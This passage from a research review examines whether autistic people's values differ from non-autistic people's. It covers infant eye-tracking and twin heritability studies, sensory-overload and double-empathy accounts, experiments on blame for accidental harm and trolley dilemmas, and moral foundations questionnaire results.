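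The autistic infants seemed to begin with ordinary levels of looking at eyes, though Jones and Klin had expected them to look less from the start. Between two and six months, the share of time spent looking at eyes rose by 3.6 percentage points a month in the non-autistic boys and fell by 4.8 points a month in the autistic boys. By 24 months, the autistic boys looked at eyes about half as much as the others and at objects about twice as much. The autistic boys whose looking at eyes fell fastest had the greatest social difficulties later ($r = -0.75$), but with 11 boys the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.27 to −0.93. The decline up to six months did not reliably predict later difficulty on its own.

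The timing can fit the social motivation hypothesis quite well. On a common account of infant development, a reflex turns newborns towards faces until the cortex takes over at around two months, and looking then depends more on what the baby has learned and wants. A baby who gets little reward from eyes would look at them while the reflex lasts and then gradually stop, but so would a baby who finds eyes uncomfortable. Di Giorgio and colleagues suggest that the reflex may instead be faulty at birth, and that the cortex compensates briefly at about two months.

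Later studies agree only in part. A 2015 study by Rutherford and colleagues, as summarised in *Early non-social behavioural indicators of autism spectrum disorder*, found that infants who turned out to be autistic looked less at eyes by three months. The review *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* puts reduced attention to faces, eyes and voices at six to eight months.

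Experiments with a real person in the room have given mixed results. The same review describes two in which infants who turned out to be autistic looked less at an adult's face, one by 12 months and the other at 6, 9 and 12 months. Two others found no difference specific to autism. *Infant responses to direct gaze and associations to autism* (Rudling, Nyström and colleagues, 2023) studied 169 infants at 10, 14 and 18 months, 35 of whom turned out to be autistic. An adult played with a toy and occasionally looked up at the infant. Infants in all the groups tended to look back, and neither how much nor how quickly they looked back reliably distinguished the autistic infants. *Less frequent face looking in infancy is related to autism likelihood status* (Thorup, Bölte and Falck-Ytter) examined films of ten-month-olds playing with a parent. Infants with a raised likelihood of autism looked at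 the parent's face less often, but looking less often was not linked to a later diagnosis. All the infants spent only about 3% of the time looking at the parent's face.

The two null results don't contradict Jones and Klin, since they come from older infants and concern looking at whole faces. But they suggest that, at least in some settings, infants can look less at eyes on a screen and still respond in a fairly ordinary way to a person who wants their attention.

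### What twins can tell us

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If genes matter, identical twins should be more alike. A rough estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences, is

$$h^2 \approx 2(r_{I} - r_{F})$$

where $r_I$ and $r_F$ are the correlations within identical and fraternal pairs.

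In *Infant viewing of social scenes is under genetic control* (2017), Constantino, Kennon-McGill and colleagues showed videos of social scenes to 41 identical and 42 fraternal twin pairs aged about 21 months. The correlation for time spent looking at eyes was 0.91 in identical pairs and 0.35 in fraternal pairs. The identical twins also tended to move their eyes at the same moments. Fifteen months later, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.25.

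The rough formula gives $2(0.91 - 0.35) = 1.12$, but a share can't exceed 1. This can happen when genes act in combination, when identical twins have more similar experiences, or when the sample is too small to estimate a correlation accurately (the fraternal twins' correlation could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.59). Constantino and colleagues put the heritability of looking at eyes and mouths at 0.86 to 0.90. They also tested 88 autistic toddlers, who looked much less at both. Given a random autistic toddler and a random non-autistic one, a classifier using only these two measures would correctly pick the autistic toddler 86% to 88% of the time. This gap is far bigger than most in the adult reward studies.

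Identical twins had similar viewing patterns even when they watched different videos. Constantino and colleagues conclude that genes affect how toddlers seek and value social information more than how they react to particular images. This is the closest the twin evidence comes to showing that genes affect social reward. But a toddler who found eyes unpleasant would also avoid them in every video, so the result fits either an inherited aversion or an inherited lack of interest.

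Looking at faces is less heritable in younger infants. In *Infants’ looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation*, Portugal, Viktorsson and colleagues (2023) showed 536 five-month-old twins arrays of five items, one of them a face. The infants spent 44% of the time looking at the face, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This preference had a heritability of 0.46, while looking at the face first had a heritability of 0.19. In *Dissociable genetic influences on eye movements*, Portugal, Taylor and colleagues (2025) report that when the same group of twins watched moving scenes with actors, the heritability of looking at faces was only 0.19, and a model with shared upbringing in place of genes fitted about as well.

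Neither experiment found a link between looking at faces and polygenic scores for autism, which add up the small effects of many common genetic variants. But in a smaller study of 81 infant siblings of autistic children, those with higher genetic scores for autism and other conditions had a shorter brain response to faces than to other images, according to an article in The Transmitter. Polygenic scores capture only part of inherited risk, so the two experiments' null results don't show that the genes behind autism have no effect on social attention. They also don't support the idea that autism is the low end of an inherited liking for faces.

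A heritable difference also need not be present at birth. Suppose genes make a baby slightly less inclined to look at people. The baby then learns less about them, its parents may respond to it differently, and the difference grows. Constantino and colleagues acknowledge that twin studies count all of this as genetic. An inherited sensitivity to noise could likewise make identical twins find parties equally unrewarding, even if both have typical social reward systems.

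### Senses and movement first

In *Sensory–movement underpinnings of lifelong neurodivergence*, Kapp (2025) argues that autism begins with differences in sensing and moving, and that the social differences follow from them. Kapp cites studies in which autistic newborns showed ordinary social attention but differed in sensation and movement, and one in which the spontaneous movements of two-day-old babies predicted autism-related behaviour in toddlerhood.

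Social contact depends heavily on timing, so a baby who moves or senses differently may find it harder. Kapp mentions a study in which autistic six-month-olds smiled at least as much as other infants, but their smiles were less closely tied to what the parent was doing. A parent may find such a baby harder to play with, but the amount of smiling doesn't suggest that the baby enjoys company less.

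Kapp also warns against assuming that a child who stops doing something has lost the underlying capacity. Newborns make stepping movements that seem to disappear after a few months, and the usual explanation is that they can't support the weight of their legs. The decline in looking at eyes could have a similarly indirect cause.

This account has two problems. First, *Reduced engagement with social stimuli in 6-month-old infants with later autism* (Jones, Venema and colleagues, 2016) reports a social difference at six months, whereas Kapp maintains that only motor control and hand–eye coordination separate autistic infants from their non-autistic siblings at that age. Second, motor difficulties could be an early sign of autism without causing it. Many siblings who never become autistic also have motor delays, and the same genes could affect movement and social reward separately.

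If Kapp is right, the innate change in autism is in the child's senses and movements, and autistic adults' values mostly show what happens when a child with ordinary social drives gets irregular feedback. If those values resemble non-autistic adults' values, that would show that moral learning tolerates such feedback, but it would be little evidence of what happens when the drives themselves are different.

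### Overwhelming rather than unrewarding

In a related account, autistic children find people rewarding but also overwhelming, because people are too loud, too bright and too unpredictable. Many autistic people describe eye contact as overwhelming, and Kapp cites evidence that some autistic people take in more sights and sounds at once than non-autistic people do, which can be useful but exhausting.

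The best infant evidence for overload comes from studies that varied the interaction. In one live experiment described in *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions*, the gap in looking at the adult's face was clearer when the adult talked and tickled than when the adult sang or played with a toy. In another study, toddlers who turned out to be autistic looked at faces more when the interaction was more predictable. If faces simply weren't rewarding to them, predictability shouldn't matter so much, though a predictable game may also be more fun.

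Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Orienting to and away from the eyes in infants*, tried to separate avoidance from indifference by first guiding infants' gaze to the eye or mouth region. Indifferent infants should be slow to look towards the eyes, and infants who find eyes uncomfortable should be quick to look away from them. According to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, infants with a raised likelihood of autism were both slow to look towards the eyes and quick to look away. An indifferent infant might also look away quickly, so the result supports indifference somewhat better than avoidance. The study can't show which of the two leads to autism, since many of these infants probably won't be autistic.

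Sensory overload and weak social reward can produce the same behaviour. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a child's expectation settles at the net value of an experience. If a smile is worth 1 but always comes with noise and glare worth −0.5, the child comes to expect 0.5, the same as a child for whom the smile itself is worth only 0.5. The difference shows only when someone removes the noise and glare. The overloaded child will then value a quiet word of thanks at 1, while the child with weak social reward will still value it at 0.5.

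A child who is often overloaded might still learn from a parent's approval at bedtime, in a familiar room with the lights low, as well as anyone does. That child could then develop ordinary values even if values depended entirely on social reward.

### Rejection and mutual misunderstanding

Other people's reactions may also make company less rewarding, as Jaswal and Akhtar argued. Kapp cites studies in which non-autistic people quickly formed negative impressions of how autistic people move. He also cites evidence that non-autistic people, particularly children, stigmatised averted eyes even more than hand-flapping.

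Rejection can't explain a change in looking behaviour at two months of age. It could explain part of the difference in teenagers and adults, who supply most of the evidence on reward. If rejection were the main cause, the gap should widen as bad experiences accumulate, but Hedger and colleagues found no detectable effect of age on the gap in looking. Nobody has followed the same children for long enough, with good measures of reward, to settle the question.

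If rejection is the main cause, ordinary values in autistic adults show only that values can survive a late loss of social reward.

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, has argued that autistic and non-autistic people experience the world differently and so each have trouble understanding the other. Milton calls this the "double empathy problem". Non-autistic people are in the majority, so the autistic person usually gets the blame. If Milton is right, autistic people should get on better with each other. Kapp reports a study in which pairs of autistic children were more in step with each other, both in their movements and socially, than pairs of non-autistic children. An account based purely on deficits would predict the opposite. But children can be in step without enjoying each other's company, and a single comparison of children can't show how far the result generalises.

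The double empathy problem implies that the reward an autistic person gets from other people may not be fixed. It would depend on who those people are, and nearly every experiment uses non-autistic faces and voices. The problem also casts doubt on the assumption that autistic and non-autistic children share an upbringing. Two siblings may have the same parents, school and bedtime stories, but if one of them is regularly misunderstood, they get different lessons about how people treat each other.

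These accounts can all be partly true of the same person. A baby with sensitive hearing may look away from a noisy aunt, miss some early practice at conversation, and get teased at school ten years later. The infant evidence fits this sequence at least as well as it fits an innate lack of social reward. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure how hard infants will work for contact with a familiar person who is quiet and predictable, and then follow those infants until they are old enough to have moral opinions. Until then, autism is better evidence about what happens to values when learning and experience are altered than about what happens when innate reward is altered.

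## Do autistic people judge harm and blame differently?

Most research on autistic people's values concerns their judgments. Participants read short stories and rate how wrong somebody's action was, or how much blame or punishment the person deserves. These ratings are weaker evidence than choices that require giving something up. But if values followed social reward closely, autistic and non-autistic people's ratings should still differ widely, and mostly they don't. The two groups largely agree about deliberate harm and disagree most clearly about accidental harm.

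### Hitting and wearing pyjamas

By about age three, children judge hitting someone more harshly than wearing pyjamas to school. They also tend to think a teacher could allow the pyjamas, but that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Psychologists call this the moral–conventional distinction, between acts that are wrong in themselves and acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them.

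In 1996 the psychologist James Blair tested whether autistic children distinguish between stories about harm to a victim and stories about breaches of classroom order. They did, including those who failed tests of understanding other people's false beliefs. *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, a short review by Margoni and Surian (2016), cites three later studies with the same result. This is some evidence against the idea that autistic children only memorise what adults disapprove of, because a child who had done that should stop objecting to hitting once the teacher permits it.

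Margoni and Surian think the test is too easy because a child can pass it using outward cues. Stories about hitting tend to have an upset victim, and stories about pyjamas don't, so a child could sort them by looking for tears. In one experiment they cite, autistic schoolchildren judged a wrong act more harshly if the victim cried, while non-autistic children did not. Autistic participants have also given poorer reasons for their answers. They did not rate moral violations as more serious than merely disgusting behaviour, such as drinking tomato soup from the bowl at a dinner party. This may mean they care more about purity.

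But tears can't be the whole explanation. Margoni and Surian also describe a 2006 study in which autistic children distinguished a distressed victim from someone who was distressed but not a victim, such as a child who cries because another child won't give up a biscuit that belongs to the other child. If the children had judged only by tears, they would have seen wrongdoing in both cases.

The objection also matters more for theories of moral understanding than for whether human values survive changes in innate drives. A child who condemns an act because it made someone cry may have a crude idea of wrongdoing, but seems to care about that person. If weak social reward left children indifferent to others, we'd expect a victim's tears to affect their judgments too little rather than too much.

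### One story, four versions

In most stories about hitting, the person means harm and causes it, so a child can reach the right verdict from either fact. Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, separated the two by crossing intention with outcome. In a story of the type they used, a visitor to a chemical plant makes a friend a cup of coffee and stirs in some white powder. There are four versions:

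| | The powder is sugar and the friend is fine | The powder is poison and the friend dies |
|---|---|---|
| **The visitor thinks it is sugar** | Neutral act | Accident |
| **The visitor thinks it is poison** | Failed attempt | Intended harm |

Thirteen autistic and 15 non-autistic adults read six stories of each type and rated the action from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). The text stayed on the screen while they decided, so nobody had to remember what the visitor believed. The autistic participants had an average IQ of 120, and in an earlier experiment they had done as well as non-autistic adults on a false-belief test.

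The groups differed reliably only on accidents, which the autistic participants judged less permissible. The reported statistics imply a difference of about $d = 1.1$, or a 78% chance that a random autistic participant judges accidents more harshly than a random non-autistic one. Because the sample was so small, the true $d$ could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9. The non-autistic group rated failed attempts as clearly worse than accidents, while the autistic group did not reliably rate either as worse.

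Young children judge in a similar way. Moran and colleagues describe an experiment in which four-year-olds heard about two people who met a lost traveller. The children thought the one who tried to help but gave wrong directions by mistake was naughtier than the one who tried to mislead the traveller and failed. Children become more forgiving of accidents between the ages of about five and eleven. Autistic adults might have stopped partway through this development, or they might have learned to solve simple false-belief problems by another method that is less useful for moral judgment.

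Studies of autistic children loosely fit this pattern. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, Fadda, Parisi and colleagues (2016) told 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic children about one character who meant well but caused harm and another who meant harm but caused none, then asked which was naughtier. Margoni and Surian list this study among the evidence that autistic children judge more by results. Other experiments they review conflict with each other. In one, autistic children judged deliberate damage more harshly than accidental damage, though they didn't mention intentions when explaining why. In another, autistic children aged 4 to 14 did not distinguish between someone who cancelled a meeting without telling anybody and someone whose bus broke down.

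The difference is not always limited to accidents. *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism*, a review, describes a study in which a confidant gave away embarrassing information, either on purpose or by mistake. Autistic adults judged the disclosure more strictly than non-autistic adults did in both cases.

### Looking for intent in the brain

Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, used brain scans to look for the source of the difference. They focused on regions that respond when people think about others' thoughts, especially the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear. Disrupting this area with magnetic pulses makes non-autistic people rely less on intentions when they judge an action.

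Participants read stories in which they themselves caused harm. One story involved a cousin's peanut allergy, and the reader learned only at the end whether "you had no idea" or "you definitely knew". The researchers compared the spatial patterns of each person's brain activity across stories. If the region distinguishes intent, the pattern for one set of accidents should be more like the pattern for other accidents than like the pattern for deliberate harms.

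In three experiments with a total of 53 non-autistic adults, brain activity patterns differed between accidental and deliberate harm. The difference was small, but people whose patterns differed more also rated the two kinds of harm more differently ($r = 0.6$). In 16 autistic adults, the patterns distinguished harmful acts from harmless ones just as well as in the non-autistic group, but did not distinguish accidental from deliberate harm. Noisy data probably doesn't explain this, since the autistic group's patterns were at least as consistent from story to story as the non-autistic group's.

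The participants' blame ratings are hard to reconcile with this result. Koster-Hale and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings because some people used only part of the scale. Non-autistic participants then blamed deliberate harm 1.58 standard deviations more than accidents. For autistic participants the difference was 1.23, nearly four-fifths as large. So the autistic participants knew who had meant harm and cared about it. They must have used information about intent that this method couldn't detect in this region, or that another region processed.

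The evidence for a difference on accidents was also weaker than in Moran and colleagues' experiment. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test ($p = 0.03$), which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction, and it was weaker in the original ratings. Ratings were available from only 11 of the 16 autistic participants, partly because some equipment was stolen.

Tsoi, Dungan and colleagues (2018), in *Neural substrates for moral judgments of psychological versus physical harm*, reanalysed scans from the same project to compare physical harm, such as giving someone food poisoning, with psychological harm, such as exposing someone to something they have a phobia of. Psychological harm seems to call for more thought about the victim's mind, so they expected the brain's response to the two types to differ less in autistic people. They found no reliable difference between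 the groups, either in the brain regions used for thinking about minds or in the ratings of wrongness. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerned the mind of the person who caused the harm. It makes it less likely that autistic people respond abnormally to minds in general when they make moral judgments, although with 16 autistic participants they could have missed a moderate difference.

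### Why would accidents seem worse?

A simple model is useful for separating the explanations. Suppose a person's blame $B$ is a weighted sum of intention and outcome:

$$B = w_I I + w_O O$$

Suppose a person assigns blame equal to $w_I I + w_O O$, where $I$ is 1 if the agent meant harm and 0 if not, $O$ is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not, and the weights $w_I$ and $w_O$ measure how much the person cares about intent and outcome. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 assigns blame of 0.3 to a harmful accident and 0.7 to a failed attempt to harm. Another person could assign the accident 0.5 for several reasons.

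- They may put less weight on intention and more on outcome, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. They should then also be more lenient about failed attempts, giving them 0.5.
- They may react more strongly to the outcome but care about intention as much as anyone, with weights of 0.7 and 0.5. Their view of failed attempts is then the usual one.
- They may have the usual weights but think the visitor was not entirely innocent. If they put $I$ at 0.3 instead of 0, the accident gets $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51$.

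Moran and colleagues favour the explanation that autistic people underuse intention and so rely on the outcome. The theory of moral judgment in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay* likewise predicts that autistic people should have trouble using harmful intentions as well as harmless ones. If so, they should judge failed attempts to do harm more leniently, but Moran and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. Their study could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this is only weak evidence against their explanation. Koster-Hale and colleagues did find that autistic adults gave less blame for deliberate harm, but this may partly result from the rescaling. It fixes each person's average, so higher ratings for accidents must be offset by lower ratings elsewhere.

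There is better evidence that autistic people react more strongly to the outcome. In *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures*, Fittipaldi, Armony and colleagues (2023) gave 30 autistic and 27 non-autistic adults stories in which a man harms someone, either accidentally or deliberately, and asked how much punishment he deserved. Half of each group read plain descriptions of the harm, and half read graphic descriptions of the same injuries. The two groups punished accidents about equally when the wording was plain, but the autistic participants punished them more when it was graphic. Graphic wording made the non-autistic participants harsher too, but only about deliberate harm.

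Autistic participants who read graphic accounts of accidents also had more activity in the amygdala and other regions involved in emotion. Fittipaldi and colleagues conclude that a strong emotional response to the harm outweighs the innocent intention. Each combination of group and wording had only about 15 people, and the study did not correct the $p$-values for the ratings for multiple comparisons, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, autistic people judge accidents more severely partly because the victim's injuries affect them more, and finding other people unrewarding would be unlikely to cause that.

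People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex make the opposite error. According to Moran and colleagues, these patients excused failed attempts to harm in the same stories, apparently because they understood the harmful intention but had little emotional response to it. Autistic people showed a weaker response to familiar faces in this region in a study that Unruh and Mosconi reviewed. If a weaker reward response to people dulled moral feeling in general, we might expect autistic people to judge more like these patients, but they don't do so for accidents and failed attempts.

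Some autistic people may also see the accidents as less innocent. Margoni and Surian cite a 2013 study in which autistic adults rated accidental harm as more intentional and more deserving of punishment than non-autistic adults did. Moran and colleagues themselves ask whether it is reasonable to assume that white powder in an unfamiliar chemical factory is sugar. A participant who thinks the visitor should have checked is arguably applying an ordinary standard of care.

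The task may also be demanding, because it requires remembering that a character believed an action was harmless while weighing that belief against the death it caused. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* notes that people in general judge more by outcomes when they have something else to think about. In 2019, Francesco Margoni and colleagues published an experiment that made the task easier for young autistic children. Most of the time, the children blamed the character who tried and failed to do harm and excused the one who caused it by accident. Three years earlier, Margoni and Surian had argued that autistic children have trouble developing judgments based on intent. The 2019 result suggests instead that the children already had the principle that intent matters, and that earlier tasks made it hard to apply.

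Stating information explicitly also seems to help autistic adults. In *The Understanding of Wrongfulness by Autistic Individuals in the Criminal Justice System* (2025), 55 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults read about crimes and explained why the behaviour was or wasn't wrong. The researchers scored how much each explanation included about intent and harm. Autistic participants scored lower overall, but the gap was smaller when the story described the harm. The score measures explanations rather than verdicts, so someone who wrote only "because it's theft" would score low even if they knew that theft is wrong.

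The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that theory of mind explains the whole difference. The researchers expected participants' scores on theory-of-mind tests to account for the gap between the groups when the stories left out intent and harm, but the scores did not. That could be because theory of mind isn't the cause, or because the tests are poor. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory*, a critical review, argues that the claim in its title has weak support and harms autistic people by casting doubt on their credibility and autonomy. Part of its case is that results from different theory-of-mind tests often don't agree. If so, "impaired theory of mind" explains little until someone specifies which ability is impaired.

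### Killing one person to save five

Sacrificial dilemmas test whether a person would do harm to prevent greater harm. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the impersonal version, you can pull a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one person instead. In the personal version, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch but not push the man. Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the moral theory that the best act produces the most welfare.

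According to the dual-process theory of moral judgment, people have an automatic emotional aversion to the thought of pushing someone, but use slower reasoning to weigh the lives saved. People who feel less for the victim should therefore be more willing to push. If autistic people cared less about others, we would expect them to be more willing too.

*Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults* (2012) reported that autistic adults gave the utilitarian answer more often than non-autistic adults and said the dilemmas upset them less. The two groups didn't differ in how appropriate they thought the act was. Those who gave utilitarian answers were worse at working out other people's thoughts and intentions, so the researchers attributed the result to weak cognitive empathy.

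Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, point out that this study used only one dilemma of each type. They asked 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults what they would do in six personal dilemmas, six impersonal dilemmas and six practical problems with no moral content. Autistic participants chose the sacrifice in personal dilemmas about 12 percentage points less often than non-autistic participants. The interval around that difference runs from 27 points less to 4 points more, so the result is compatible with no difference, but not with autistic people being much more likely to choose the sacrifice. Autistic participants also found every scenario more emotionally arousing, including the practical problems.

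Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own feelings, might explain why the two studies disagree. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* found that people with this difficulty are more willing to harm someone for the greater good, apparently because they feel less concern for the victim. If the autistic group in the 2012 study included many people with alexithymia, they could have produced the effect. In Patil and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 15 autistic participants and none of the non-autistic participants had alexithymia.

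Patil and colleagues therefore estimated the influence of autistic traits and alexithymia separately, after allowing for age, gender and depression. In standard deviations, the result was roughly

$$U = 0.84L - 0.70A$$

where $U$ is willingness to make the sacrifice, $L$ is alexithymia and $A$ is autistic traits. An autistic person who is one standard deviation above average on both comes out at $+0.14$, almost no different from anyone else. An equally autistic person with average alexithymia comes out at $-0.70$ and would be distinctly reluctant to push. So a researcher could find that autistic people are more utilitarian, less utilitarian or the same, depending on how many participants have alexithymia.

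According to Patil and colleagues, the two traits work through different feelings. People with more alexithymia had less empathic concern, the wish to protect someone from harm. People with more autistic traits had more personal distress, meaning that tense situations involving other people overwhelmed them, and this made them recoil from doing the act. The second effect isn't obviously moral, because someone who can't bear the scene may refuse to push the man without valuing his life more highly.

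This explanation is attractive, but it is based on data from 15 people. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from such small samples are unstable, and the link between alexithymia and low empathic concern was only marginally significant. The equation is best read as an example of how opposite effects can cancel out.

Age may also matter. *Development of Moral Judgments in Impersonal and Personal Dilemmas* examined answers from childhood to late adolescence. Willingness to make the sacrifice in personal dilemmas declined more slowly with age in autistic young people, and this slower decline was associated with greater social difficulties. As with accidents, some of the difference could be a developmental delay, so a study of 12-year-olds might find a gap that a study of 30-year-olds would not.

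### Reaching the same answer by another route

Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015) studied less drastic behaviour in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*. They showed 25 autistic and 22 non-autistic participants 100 statements designed to provoke an emotion, such as "I bought you a present", "I could easily hurt you" and "I broke your phone on purpose". Participants rated how acceptable it would be to say each statement to somebody, and later identified the emotion it made them feel. The researchers had matched the groups so that they had similar levels of alexithymia.

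Autistic and non-autistic participants did not differ in what they found acceptable. But among non-autistic participants, alexithymia was strongly correlated with less typical judgments ($r = 0.72$). Those with more alexithymia thought it more acceptable to frighten or anger others and less acceptable to make them happy. Autistic participants showed no such relationship ($r = -0.05$). Alexithymia varied less in the autistic group, which would weaken the correlation, but a standard correction suggests it would fall only to about 0.55. The difference between the two correlations therefore looks real, though the samples were small.

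Brewer and colleagues suggest that non-autistic people consult their own feelings to decide whether a remark is acceptable, so those who can't read their feelings misjudge remarks. Autistic people may instead rely on learned social norms, which they can apply whether or not they can name what they feel. This is hard to reconcile with Patil and colleagues' finding that alexithymia did affect autistic people's answers. The results may conflict because the tasks differ. There is a well-known rule against threatening people, but no agreed rule about pushing a man off a bridge to save five others.

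If Brewer and colleagues are right, autistic people who lack the emotional responses that usually guide moral judgment can still make ordinary judgments, but only because their culture supplies the norms.

*Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability* (Rajerison, Desnavailles and colleagues, 2025) also found that autistic and non-autistic people made similar decisions but justified them differently. In the experiment, 30 autistic and 31 non-autistic adults responded to six dilemmas, once immediately and once after 20 seconds of reflection. The groups' decisions differed only in the immediate answer to the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The groups also differed in how acceptable they rated the action in a story about an accidental collision, which fits the earlier research on accidents.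 Their justifications differed in four of the six dilemmas, including the trolley and the footbridge.

Direct tests give little support to the idea that autistic people reason their way to moral conclusions that others feel. In *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, carefully matched autistic and non-autistic adults made moral judgments about characters in various scenarios. Autistic participants described themselves as less intuitive, but the groups did not differ meaningfully in how much they deliberated. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* reports that autistic children who make the same judgments as others more often repeat the story back or give short, concrete reasons. This may only be a difference in how they explain themselves, since a child who says "because he hit her" hasn't necessarily thought about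 it differently from one who talks at length about fairness.

### Different minds or different values?

Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Morality in autism spectrum disorder*, reviewed the research on moral decision making in autistic children and adults. They point out that it has been dominated by theories in which moral judgment develops out of an understanding of other people's minds. Researchers expected autistic people to have trouble understanding other people's minds, so they designed stories in which the moral judgment depends on what somebody believed. This is partly why accidents are so prominent in the findings. There is much less research on whether autistic and non-autistic people disagree about, say, how much we owe to strangers.

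Within that limit, most of the differences seem to lie in how people interpret and weigh the facts of a case rather than in what they value. Autistic people condemn deliberate harm about as strongly as others do, and far more than accidental harm. The difference between autistic and non-autistic people's judgments of accidents seems to shrink or disappear when the task is simpler or the description is less gruesome. If the two groups deeply disagreed about whether intentions matter, such changes shouldn't have so much effect.

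"Trouble reading minds" is too simple a description. In Moran and colleagues' experiment, the story stated what the visitor believed, and the participants could solve false-belief problems. If they had a difficulty, it was in giving an innocent belief more weight than a terrible result. Strong emotion about the harm, a stricter idea of carelessness and the effort of combining conflicting information could all contribute, probably to different degrees in different people.

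Some of the gap may still be a real difference in values. Many non-autistic people also think that someone who causes a death should bear some blame, however innocent they were, and some laws reflect this view. To test whether autistic people hold it more often, researchers could add to the story that the visitor checked the label and that someone had switched the containers. If autistic participants then excused the visitor as readily as everyone else, the disagreement would have been about whether the visitor was careless. If they still blamed the visitor more, even with plain wording and plenty of time, they would seem to hold a stricter principle.

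Even a stricter principle would be poor evidence that values depend on social reward. The worry was that people who find others unrewarding would care too little about harming them, but a stricter principle would mean caring more about harm than non-autistic people do, or at least forgiving it less. The similarities also call for caution, because none of these experiments compared autistic people who enjoy company with autistic people who don't. In several of them the average IQ was 115 or higher, so the similarities may not extend to autistic people with lower IQs.

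## Which values do autistic people hold, and are they more sensitive to injustice?

Some researchers have asked autistic people directly how much they care about values such as loyalty, fairness and respect for authority, because ratings of accidents and runaway trolleys are a poor guide to this. In questionnaires, autistic people report caring about preventing harm as much as non-autistic people do, and about fairness as much or slightly more. In some samples they report caring less about loyalty, authority and purity. Many autistic people also describe a strong sense of justice, but nobody has properly measured whether it is stronger than other people's.

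### Five moral foundations

Most of this research uses moral foundations theory, which holds that people build their moral codes from at least five concerns. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* (Greenberg, Holt and colleagues, 2024) describes care as concern for the vulnerable and a dislike of violence, and fairness as giving people what they are owed. Loyalty means putting the interests of one's group first, and authority covers respect for leaders and a preference for order. Purity, which the paper calls sanctity, concerns holiness and keeping things free from contamination. Psychologists call loyalty, authority and purity "binding" values because they hold groups together, and care and fairness "individualizing" values because they concern the needs of individuals.

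If social reward shapes some values and not others, the binding values seem most likely to depend on it. Autistic people should then score lower than non-autistic people on binding values and about the same on care.

The standard measure is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In the first part, people rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second part, they rate how far they agree with statements such as "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural". The score for each foundation, such as care, is the average of its answers, so someone who answers 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 to the care questions scores 4. Like ratings of blame, these scores measure judgments, not choices that require a sacrifice.

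### What autistic adults endorse

Greenberg and colleagues compared 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adults who filled in the questionnaire on research websites, and analysed women and men separately. Care scores did not differ reliably in either sex. Autistic women scored higher than non-autistic women on fairness and lower on loyalty and authority, but not on purity. The reported statistics imply differences of roughly $d = 0.3$ to $0.35$, so a randomly chosen autistic woman would have about a 60% chance of scoring higher on fairness than a randomly chosen non-autistic woman. Autistic and non-autistic men did not differ reliably on any foundation, though autistic men scored slightly higher on fairness ($p = 0.08$). The abstract gives the stronger impression that autistic people scored lower on all three binding values.

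Autistic women also rated fairness above care, as did both autistic and non-autistic men. Only non-autistic women rated care above fairness.

Greenberg and colleagues also found that scores on a questionnaire of autistic traits were mostly unrelated to the five foundations. This is only weak evidence that values don't depend closely on social reward, because the questionnaire also covers things like attention to detail.

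A smaller group of 85 autistic and 173 non-autistic people answered further questions about how they think and feel. People who were more easily moved by others' feelings tended to score higher on care, whether they were autistic ($r = 0.29$) or not ($r = 0.39$). Systemizing, the drive to analyse or build rule-based systems, was correlated with higher fairness scores among autistic people ($r = 0.24$) but not among non-autistic people ($r = -0.04$). Greenberg and colleagues suggest that autistic people rely more on systemizing than non-autistic people do when they judge what is fair, even where both groups reach similar judgments. The difference between these two correlations is only just significant by a standard test, so the idea needs testing in a larger sample.

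They also mention autistic people's "attraction to libertarian politics", but they didn't ask the autistic participants about politics. They inferred this from a separate sample of 7,595 people, whom they hadn't asked about diagnoses. Of those with the strongest preference for systemizing over empathizing, 10% of the women and 17% of the men called themselves libertarian, compared with 7% of the whole sample, but far more of that group called themselves liberal.

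Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024), in *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, found a more consistent difference in binding values. They gave the questionnaire to 18 autistic and 44 non-autistic adults in the Boston area, and then to 205 autistic and 238 non-autistic adults online. They published their predictions for the online study before running it. After they adjusted for age, gender and politics, autistic participants rated binding values lower by 0.63 points on a six-point scale in Boston and by 0.24 points online (about $d = 0.27$).

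The adjustment for politics matters because conservatives usually give binding values more weight, and the autistic participants online were less conservative than the others. One step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale went with a rise of 0.31 points in binding values, a larger difference than autism predicted.

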